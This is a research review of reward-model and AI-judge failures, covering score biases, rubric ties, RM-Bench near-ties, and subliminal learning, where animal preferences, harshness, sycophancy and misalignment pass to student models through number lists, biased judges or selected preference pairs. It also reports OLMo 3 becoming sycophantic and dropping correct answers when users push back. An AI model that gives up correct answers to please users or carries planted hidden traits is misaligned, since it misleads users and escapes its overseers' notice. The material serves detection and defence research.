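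Reward clustering limited the hedging and preserved performance on the task. Clipping, a simpler method that cuts off extreme scores, worked well with the 90 to 10 split but failed badly with the other split. Cutting off high scores may remove the reward for doing the task but leave the reward for hedging.

The hedging was visible and some of the labels explicitly favoured it, so the experiment concerns a minor preference that training amplifies, not a feature that gains weight without anyone preferring it. It shows that a small share of the labels can come to dominate a policy when the behaviour they favour is easy to produce.

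In a second set of runs, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four existing reward models without planting anything. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 60,000 prompts with either the original or the merged scores, then tested it on instruction-following and two sets of mathematics problems. The four reward models, three tests and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model gave 24 comparisons. Training with merged scores produced results that were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and not clearly different in the other 14.

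Each condition had only three runs, so some results counted as "not clearly different" were far apart. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, accuracy on the harder mathematics set averaged 51.6% with the original scores and 33.4% with merged ones. In one of the merged runs, the model had collapsed and answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. According to the paper, training on the original scores sometimes fails in the same way. The results favour merging overall, but they come from one small model and one training algorithm, and they don't establish that merging is always safe.

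### When a description of the user changes the score

An evaluator can also give the same response different scores depending on the context. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave three reward models GPT-4o's answers to 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas. The models scored each answer once with no information about the user and once with each of six psychological profiles, which listed personality scores, values and attitudes to risk.

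ArmoRM's scores were 0.76 standard deviations higher with the profile of a distressed and vulnerable user than with no profile, while those of Skywork and a model based on DeBERTa were 1.12 and 1.08 lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on ArmoRM would learn to favour vulnerable users, and one trained on Skywork would learn the opposite.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Skywork's scores fell by between 1.02 and 1.12 standard deviations for all six profiles, including a confident, ambitious one. The long block of text in the prompt may explain most of the drop, and the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. ArmoRM's scores varied more between profiles, with increases ranging from 0.31 to 0.77.

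A shift in score also may not affect training. If a profile lowers the score of every response to a question by the same amount, their order doesn't change, and GRPO still reinforces the same ones. Training a reward model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt does nothing to keep its scores consistent across prompts. Harry and colleagues scored one answer per question, so they could not tell whether a profile changes which answer scores highest. The shift would matter to a developer who keeps only training examples above a fixed score, who would discard more conversations with some users than with others.

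Whether the scores should stay the same is also debatable. Harry and colleagues argue that a good answer to an anxious person differs from a good answer to a confident one. If so, a single fixed answer can't be equally good for both, and an evaluator should score it differently for each. They wrote 50 of the questions so that the right response would depend on the user, and the profiles had larger effects on those questions than on the others. Some of that effect may be appropriate, but to find out, someone would have to ask people with different needs to rate the answers.

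### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case from a deployed system. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. It used the words in metaphors, and later models used them more.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality that was meant to be playful. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, a separate reward encouraged the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same problem, this reward gave higher scores to those with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to those without in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

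The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins without it rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own outputs, which by then mentioned goblins more often, as training data. It removed the reward, filtered the data and retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

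The comparison doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again, as in *DynaCF*, would separate the two effects. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report such a test or explain how the reward worked or what any raters had been asked.

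Readers can see mentions of goblins, so this case concerns a visible difference that nobody had asked raters about. It is still useful evidence of how evaluators go wrong in practice, because a small preference in one reward affected answers to users who had never chosen the personality that reward was meant for. OpenAI also relied on people noticing the problem, which they couldn't have done if the reward had favoured a pattern invisible to readers. Users complained about the model's manner, and a safety researcher who had run into a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for them. Even with that help, the company took several months and several models to find the cause.

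## Tests of evaluators that miss differences people see

An evaluator that gave every response the same score would pass any test of oversensitivity. Researchers test for the opposite fault, excessive invariance, by checking whether an evaluator's output changes between two items that people tell apart, usually because one is right and the other wrong. They first ran these tests on image classifiers. Some current text evaluators show the fault even on simple arithmetic.

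### Image classifiers

After finding excessive invariance in their reversible network, Jacobsen and colleagues tried a similar attack on ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier. They adjusted the pixels of one picture, without changing its visible content, until the network's outputs matched those for a different picture.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" argues that classifiers miss differences people see in large part because they are trained with cross-entropy, a penalty that depends only on the probability assigned to the correct label. Once one cue predicts the label, the classifier gains almost nothing by using the others. In one experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images but got 74% wrong when the pixel was missing, although the digits were as legible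 as before.

The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models is cross-entropy with two options. If the longer response wins nearly every comparison in the training data, a reward model that already tracks length can lower its loss only slightly by also tracking factual accuracy.

Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse, and an example from Tramèr and colleagues helps to explain why. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Suppose moving the 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels (an invented figure). A classifier trained to ignore every change of up to 60 pixels must also ignore the 20-pixel change that makes a 5. If it learns to ignore only changes of fewer than 20 pixels, moving the digit may still change its answer. No limit on the number of pixels avoids both errors, because people don't judge similarity by counting pixels.

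Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that solves this problem is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Text has the same problem, because deleting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase that changes most of the words may preserve it.

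To measure the effect, they altered digits automatically or by hand and asked 40 people to label them. They counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Permitted change | Digits that changed for people |
|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, chosen automatically | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatically | 21% |
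| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatically | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tested classifiers on the automatically altered digits that people now labeled differently. When only a small number of pixels had changed, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new label 80% of the time, and five robust ones agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. With brightness changes of up to 0.4, the ordinary classifier agreed 51% of the time and one of the robust ones only 8%.

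One classifier was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any brightness change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right, even for altered images that people label differently.

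Standard test images don't reveal this fault because they include few borderline digits. Crude features can also work well on them. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as one such feature, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset and small changes to an image barely affect the count. They used handwritten digits because no other image task had strongly robust classifiers at the time, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

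### Rubrics that add up points

A rubric splits a judgment into yes-or-no criteria, each worth a set number of points. An AI judge checks the criteria, and the response's reward is its share of the available points. For example, a rubric for "What should I do about a minor burn?" might give 2 points for advising cool running water, 1 for warning against ice and 1 for explaining when to see a doctor.

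| Response | Running water (2) | No ice (1) | When to see a doctor (1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Three criteria can produce eight patterns of verdicts but only five totals here, so some patterns must share a reward. A and B get the same reward, although only A explains how to treat the burn.

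Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, state the general result. Let w_j be the points for criterion j, and let G_j be 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = Σ w_j G_j / Σ w_j.

Two responses to the same prompt get equal rewards if their values of Σ w_j G_j are equal, because the denominator is the same for both. This is a fault only if people think one response is better than the other. The person who wrote the burn rubric may have wanted running water to be the most important criterion without meaning that the other two together could make up for its absence.

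To measure how often ties occur, Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and compared responses in groups of eight. The two responses received the same reward in 5.8% of pairs on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. The researchers then replaced the sum with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, so a response can earn more for meeting a criterion that most responses fail. The share of tied pairs fell to 3.6% on medical prompts and 19.1% on science prompts.

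Most of the remaining ties are probably between responses with identical verdicts, which no formula based on verdicts alone can separate. Adding up the points therefore caused few of the ties on the science prompts. Most arose earlier, when the judge reduced each response to a list of yes-or-no verdicts. That step also discards anything the rubric leaves out, so a response that met all three burn criteria but also recommended butter would get full marks.

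Item response theory also breaks ties using a model of quality that may not match people's preferences. A response that meets a rare criterion isn't necessarily better than one that meets a common but essential criterion.

### AI judges with five ratings

A judge can give one overall rating instead of checking a list of criteria. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked three open models to rate the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5. The most probable rating was 5 for 55% of responses with Qwen3-8B, 69% with Llama 3.1 70B and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. If a developer used only the most probable rating, two responses picked at random would both get a 5 about 30%, 48% and 59% of the time, respectively.

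The probabilities a judge assigns to each digit contain more information than the digit alone. A judge that puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 has an average rating of 4.9, while one with a 70–30 split averages 4.7, though 5 is the most probable digit in both cases. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used these averages as the open judges' scores, but the scores still clustered near the top, with medians between 4.62 and 4.89.

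Averaging ten sampled ratings of each response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still left 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied for one judge and 36% for the other. Some of these ties may be correct, since 22% of the preference pairs in the training data of HelpSteer2, a public collection of human judgments, are also ties. Measuring how many of a judge's ties are errors requires pairs on which people have a clear preference.

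### Answers with one thing wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, both answers usually come from GPT-4o. For factual questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors into its answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

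In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model called URM gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that raters would choose the correct answer barely more than half the time. A rater who knows the physics would easily choose the correct answer, although one who doesn't might see that the words differ without knowing which is right.

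The benchmark counts this pair as a success because the correct answer scored higher. Its accuracy figures can therefore hide near-ties that a test with a tolerance would detect.

Liu and colleagues also wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table groups them by which answer has the more elaborate style. The first row shows a hypothetical model that scores answers only by their style.

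| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (hypothetical) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM 8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

The middle column is the best measure of sensitivity to content, because style can't decide those comparisons. A reward model that detected the error in half the pairs and chose at random on the rest would score 75%, about the same as Skywork. Even this figure overstates sensitivity to subtle errors, because it includes safety questions on which one response helps and the other refuses, an obvious difference. Across all nine comparisons, Skywork's accuracy was 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

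Nemotron's correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, even though it scores wordiness separately. Scoring correctness separately from style therefore doesn't ensure that an evaluator will detect errors.

These results describe reward models from 2024 and are a poor guide to newer ones, although *AdaJudge* (2026) still used RM-Bench to evaluate reward models. It is also uncertain whether RM-Bench results predict the performance of trained policies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the two, but they had only four reward models and the correlation was not significant (p = 0.07).

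### Prompts that look alike

A reward model can also miss a difference between prompts. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. One asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The reward model should score each prompt's correct answer above the other prompt's answer, and it should score each answer higher under the right prompt than under the wrong one.

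| | Right answer chosen for a prompt | Right prompt chosen for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Reward models based on LLaMA 7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from three of the paper's authors, who judged 100 examples and took a majority vote. The reward models did little better than guessing, but their training had not prepared them well for this test. That training compares two responses to the same prompt, so a model can do well by recognising good writing without checking that the response answers the question. It never compares the same response under two prompts, which is the comparison measured in the last column.

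Newer reward models do much better on an easier version of this test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response with its original prompt and with four unrelated prompts. For five reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the original prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses. Unrelated prompts are much easier to reject than near-identical ones, so this result doesn't show that the models would pass the test with the primary colours.

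### Missing or unused information

A low benchmark score doesn't show where the evaluator lost the difference between two answers. Suppose a reward model's internal state has two numbers, and the score is the first. If a right answer produces (3, 1) and a wrong one produces (3, −1), both score 3, because the second number distinguishes them but isn't used in the score. If both answers produce (3, 0), the information is missing from the internal state, and no change to the final scoring step can recover it.

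Researchers can distinguish these cases with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states. They record the network's internal state for examples with known answers, fit a weighted sum of its values to predict those answers, and test the probe on new examples. If the probe succeeds where the network's own output fails, the network's internal states contained the information but the network didn't use it.

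Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied this method to six open language models, before and after the training that turned them into assistants. One test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock asked the models whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities they gave to "True" and "False". The probes read the internal state at the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the network.

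The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Before assistant training, several models' own answers did not, although those models still had the information needed to answer correctly. Assistant training then fixed their answers.

When Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, assistant training instead made their answers worse on average. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and were often reversed. Laubrock then fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Adding the labelled texts improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. A small number of labels can therefore make a model's answers depend on information they did not previously use, but the answers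 may be wrong for a different kind of text.

These experiments tested answers to questions, not reward scores. A probe would be easy to apply to a reward model, though, because the model's scoring head is also a weighted sum of its final internal state. The only difference is that a researcher fits the probe's weights to known right and wrong answers instead of raters' choices. If a probe on the final state separated RM-Bench pairs that the score did not, a new head could in principle use the same information. If only a probe at an earlier stage succeeded, the later stages would have lost the information or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

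A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may still be present in a more complicated form. A successful probe may also have found only something that accompanies the right answer. For instance, if every correct solution in the examples were longer than the incorrect ones, the probe could succeed by detecting length. The examples therefore need the same controls for style as the benchmark.

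The reversible network that Jacobsen and colleagues built loses no information before its classifier selects the values that decide the label, which makes it an unusually clear case of unused information. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on the unused values did better than the original. Training the network to keep information about the digit out of those values cut its error rate on images without the pixel that gave away the label from 57% to 35%.

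Rubrics and ratings can lose information in both ways. The verdicts on burn responses A and B differ, but adding up the points discards the difference. No verdict covers the advice to use butter, so a better scoring formula would not help.

### What a policy can do when scores tie

GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a policy produces burn responses A, B and C, which get rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and a fourth that only warns against ice, which gets 0.25. The average is 0.5, so training makes C more likely and the fourth response less likely, while A and B have an advantage of zero. If all four had the same reward, the policy would learn nothing from the group.

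Reward therefore neither improves nor protects the qualities that distinguish tied responses. A policy that usually advises running water could switch to the other two criteria without losing reward. Whether it does depends on its initial behavior, what it learns from other prompts, and any penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty may preserve the original model's faults along with its good advice.

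Training can change how often a policy produces each of two responses even when they earn equal rewards. If A and B both score above the group's average and the policy already produces A more often, training reinforces A more often. A's initial lead can then grow even though the reward doesn't favour it.

The policy is more likely to lose the unscored quality if giving it up makes something else easier to achieve. In the RM-Bench example, changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer then raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66. A policy could add the phrase to the correct answer instead, but it would earn almost no extra reward for keeping the physics right. If checking facts left less room for phrases like that one, training would favour the phrases.

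## Training experiments with signals no reader can see

A language model can learn a preference for owls from lists of numbers that contain nothing about owls. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiments, the model that wrote the training data had the preference. Other researchers have since given the preference only to the model that scores the data, which makes subliminal learning a possible problem for learned evaluators too.

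### Learning a preference from numbers

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give a language model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and filter out any answer that breaks the format or refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
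4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and written reasoning, and found that misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student. They proved that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used summaries of news stories instead of numbers. A preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

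A reader can see that two lists contain different numbers, so the lists are not strictly metamers. But the reader presumably can't tell which list came from the cat-loving teacher. The model can pick up that difference. Hu and colleagues found that its average prediction loss on the teachers' numbers was 0.41 with the teacher's instruction and 0.52 with its default one. However, the researchers in these experiments filtered the data with fixed rules or another AI model and did not test human readers. A reader who tallied the digits might do better than chance.

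### How numbers can carry a trait

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student model learns a steering vector, a fixed list of values that researchers add to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour. They found that an instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding one such vector. The vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student that learns the vector because it helps predict the numbers also becomes more likely to mention cats when asked about animals.

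To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher's internal state but kept the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead added the vector without the instruction, students did acquire the preference. Undoing a trained student's change along the learned vector removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

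The vector also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, its effect on the original model's stated favourite correlated at 0.75 with how often students acquired the preference. For the four animals where adding the vector had no effect, the students did not acquire the preference.

This mechanism would explain why number lists rarely pass a trait to a different model. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen generated with the same trait. Training an OLMo student on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push it towards its own version of the vector.

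Some apparent limits on subliminal learning may come from the training recipe. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. The "rank" of the added weights limits how complex a change they can make. A LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …*, reports transfer at every rank after tuning the training settings. Hu and colleagues found that Llama students learned almost nothing under the standard recipe but learned the preference when their instructions included 16 random tokens. A student's failure to acquire a trait is therefore poor evidence that the data don't contain it.

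### Preferences from a biased judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, gave the trait to the judge and left the student neutral. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence. They scored each continuation by taking the judge's log-probability for it under an instruction to love a particular animal and subtracting the judge's log-probability for it under a neutral instruction. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response.

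They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Then they asked both students about their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. When the judge favoured lions, the first student gave "lion" a higher probability than the second on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for cats and 52%, or about chance, for pandas.

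The judge's selection can carry up to 4.3 bits of information, more than the one bit the paper attributes to each label, because the judge determines which of five continuations is the winner and which is the loser, and there are 20 such pairs. This is still far less than the hundreds of bits that a teacher's written answer can carry.

The abstract reports that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training, which was true when students were fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone. With DPO, the effect was much larger for cats and lions in the first round, but it weakened in the second round for all three animals.

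The effect was also less reliable when the judge answered in words, as AI judges usually do. With a judge that had only been instructed to love the animal, the student with normal labels came out ahead on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Labels with no signal should give about 50% on average, so the 0% result suggests that two students can differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the judge's trait. This also makes the 96% for lions less convincing, because all 50 questions compare the same two students.

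### Reinforcement learning from a judge's full score

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the trait, which ordinary training does not do. Kim and Choi (2026) therefore used the judge's full score as the reward in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate that subtracting a neutral judge's score would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their design.

The students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each student's judge was a copy of its original model, given a favourite animal by an instruction or by fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, under rules that excluded the animals' names, and the judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it. The student trained on its own lists with GRPO, in groups of eight, for 80 steps, and received no text from the judge.

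Training can change a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi dealt with this by running the training in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that preferred different animals. Suppose one judge prefers sloths and the other lemurs. If B is the log-probability the student gives to "sloth" minus the log-probability it gives to "lemur", averaged over 40 questions, the transfer is

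S = ½ [(change in B with the sloth judge) − (change in B with the lemur judge)].

In eight such pairs, B rose by 0.050 on average with the sloth judge and fell by 0.097 with the lemur judge, so S was 0.073.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of instilling the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 experiments, which they call cells. They excluded two cells before any judging because too few of the student's initial lists followed the rules. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. One more met a looser threshold of 10%. All 18 effects were in the direction of the judge's preference, and six came from lists of numbers. The other 28 cells could have effects too small to detect.

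The effects are small. An S of 0.035, typical of the established cells, means the relative likelihood of the two names differs between the paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave the two animals an even chance, the other would give the favoured one about 51.7%. In the cell with the largest effect, the factor was about 1.18.

Sampled answers often did not change. Kim and Choi tested them in twelve cells and found shifts towards the judge's animal in two, each of less than one percentage point. Neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests, and transfer had not been established in one of the two cells.

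### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges with different favourites score the same lists differently. | Clearly present in 45 of 46 cells |
| Absorption | Reinforcing the lists that a judge favours also moves the student towards that judge's animal. | Correlation of about 0.5 with transfer across 35 cells |
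| Transfer | The small pushes accumulate as the student's lists change during training. | Established in 18 cells; the direction of the push sometimes reversed along the way |
| Behaviour | The shift affects the words the student would use in an answer. | Little or no change in most sampled answers |

Absorption explains why a judge can have a trait without passing it on. For each list c, let d(c) be half the difference between the two judges' scores after GRPO standardises them, and let k(c) be how far reinforcing that list moves the student's preference. The transfer from the first training step is roughly proportional to the sum of d(c) × k(c).

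Suppose four lists have d values of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If their k values are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the products dk sum to 1.4 and the preference moves towards the first judge's animal. If the k values are 1, −2, −2 and 1, the products sum to zero. The judges disagree equally in both cases, but in the second their disagreement has no overall effect on the student.

The signals in the lists were fairly simple. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they preferred larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. Most of these number preferences remained when the instruction changed from "love" to "hate", so they came mainly from the presence of the animal's name, not from an attitude towards it. A person could probably detect such patterns by counting letters or averaging the numbers, but would be unlikely to notice them when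 reading one list at a time.

Kim and Choi also tested which part of the reward transferred the trait. They split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed, then trained on the average alone. In the two cells they tested, the trait no longer transferred, but the students changed as much overall and followed the rules as well as before. The design partly guarantees the loss of transfer, because nothing in the training systematically makes paired students diverge when their rewards are identical. The test does show that the average was enough to produce the rest of the learning, so the trait depended on a few per cent of the variation in the reward.

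### Judges from other models

The results changed when the judge was not a copy of the student's original model. Kim and Choi had the other student's model score each student's lists, and they did not establish transfer in any of the 46 cells. They also did not establish it in 16 further tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, including some from the student's own model family.

These judges still scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists from the student's own judge. The correlation between the two sets of preferences was at most 0.12. Transfer therefore failed at absorption. Using a judge from another family may reduce this risk, but the tests could have missed small effects.

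Kim and Choi's scoring method also differs from that of most AI judges because it uses log-probabilities, which register tiny differences between lists. They found that replacing the scores with ranks had no detectable effect on transfer in two cells, so the exact size of the differences is not essential. Ratings from 1 to 5 often tie, so they would probably still hide much of the signal. An evaluator that fails to distinguish responses could then block a hidden preference as a side effect.

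### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges instructed to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment covered three traits, two students and two kinds of list, with 40 pairs of runs for each of the 12 combinations.

Transfer was established in seven cells at some point during training and in six at the end. In two of those six, the student had moved away from the judge's trait. Both used Qwen and numbers, one with the rude judge and one with the persuasive judge. A developer therefore cannot assume that a student will move in the same direction as its judge.

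The clearest case was Qwen trained on invented words with the harsh judge. Its description of its own style moved towards "harsh", with an effect size of 0.95. This effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shift across runs, so it measures how consistent the shift was, not how harsh Qwen became.

The paper says that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers, which here are the probabilities of statements the student might make about its own manner. The choice implied by those probabilities moved with the judge in three cells, by at most one percentage point in each. Kim and Choi did not test whether the students became ruder or harsher towards users.

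### Hidden traits in ordinary comparisons

A dataset can pass on a trait even if nobody changes a response or a label. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which only chooses which comparisons to keep. The method takes an instruction that describes a trait and measures how much it increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one.

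Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −42 and −44 without the instruction, and −40 and −45 with it. The chosen response's lead grows from 2 to 5, so the pair scores 3. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. In one demonstration, Aden-Ali and colleagues started with preference data that contained no Spanish and scored it using an instruction to respond in Spanish. A student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish.

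They attribute the effect to many small correlations adding up. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student 0.01 units towards Spanish and 1 unit in a random direction on some unrelated measure. After 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards Spanish add up to 250 units, while the random pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving about √25,000, or 158. No single pair would look suspicious. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such effects as amplifying tendencies the model already has, not as teaching it something new.

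Hu and colleagues repeated the method with more serious traits. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in a public preference dataset, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. DPO training on these pairs increased the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on randomly selected pairs.

This cross-model transfer contrasts with Kim and Choi's results, probably because ordinary responses contain many associations that different models share, such as those between tone, wording and agreement, while lists of numbers mostly carry quirks of one model. If so, people may also find the signals in ordinary responses more easily. Someone who compared thousands of selected pairs with a random sample might notice a difference in tone, but nobody has tested this.

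### A trait that nobody planted

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the trait and gave it to a teacher, a judge or a selection method, so these experiments can't show how often ordinary judges have hidden traits that matter. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a case from a real training process in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on factual questions that it had answered correctly. When a user then challenged the answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

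The preference data had no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the comparisons involved multi-turn conversations, and the chosen responses agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones. But in about half of the dataset, all the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and all the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

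Training on that half alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen responses was relative to the one that wrote the rejected responses, the more sycophantic the student tended to be.

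Larger models are usually more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between large and small models. The result still resembles the theoretical problem in which an unseen feature increases with quality. Raters would probably also prefer the larger model's answers, for good reasons, and could not tell from those answers that training a student on this preference would make it more likely to abandon correct answers.

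Filtering out the 60,000 comparisons that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy had little effect. Logit-linear selection also failed to find an especially sycophantic subset, and its top 25,000 pairs raised the rate less than 3 percentage points more than a random 25,000 did. Blank, Ying and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the dataset. They had more success with comparisons that GPT-4.1 selected from the outputs of 23 models, which caused less than half the increase.

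### Finding a hidden trait

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that looks for an instruction that would explain a dataset. If a teacher wrote the data while following an instruction, that instruction should make the data easiest to predict. SALVE first learns vectors that can take the place of an instruction. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words and searches for the wording that best predicts the data.

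SALVE recovered 20 instructions from number lists generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the instructions named the right animal. LARGO, a related earlier method, got 17 right, and seven other methods got none. SALVE also worked on data from which student models had failed to learn the preference.

SALVE was less precise on the comparisons selected for sycophancy and misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction that let an AI auditor identify the trait. Randomly selected data almost never produced such an instruction. The recovered instructions also contained irrelevant material, including a remark about being judgmental about carbs. Hu and colleagues tested only data constructed to carry a trait, so SALVE might not detect a diffuse signal like the one in OLMo 3's training data.

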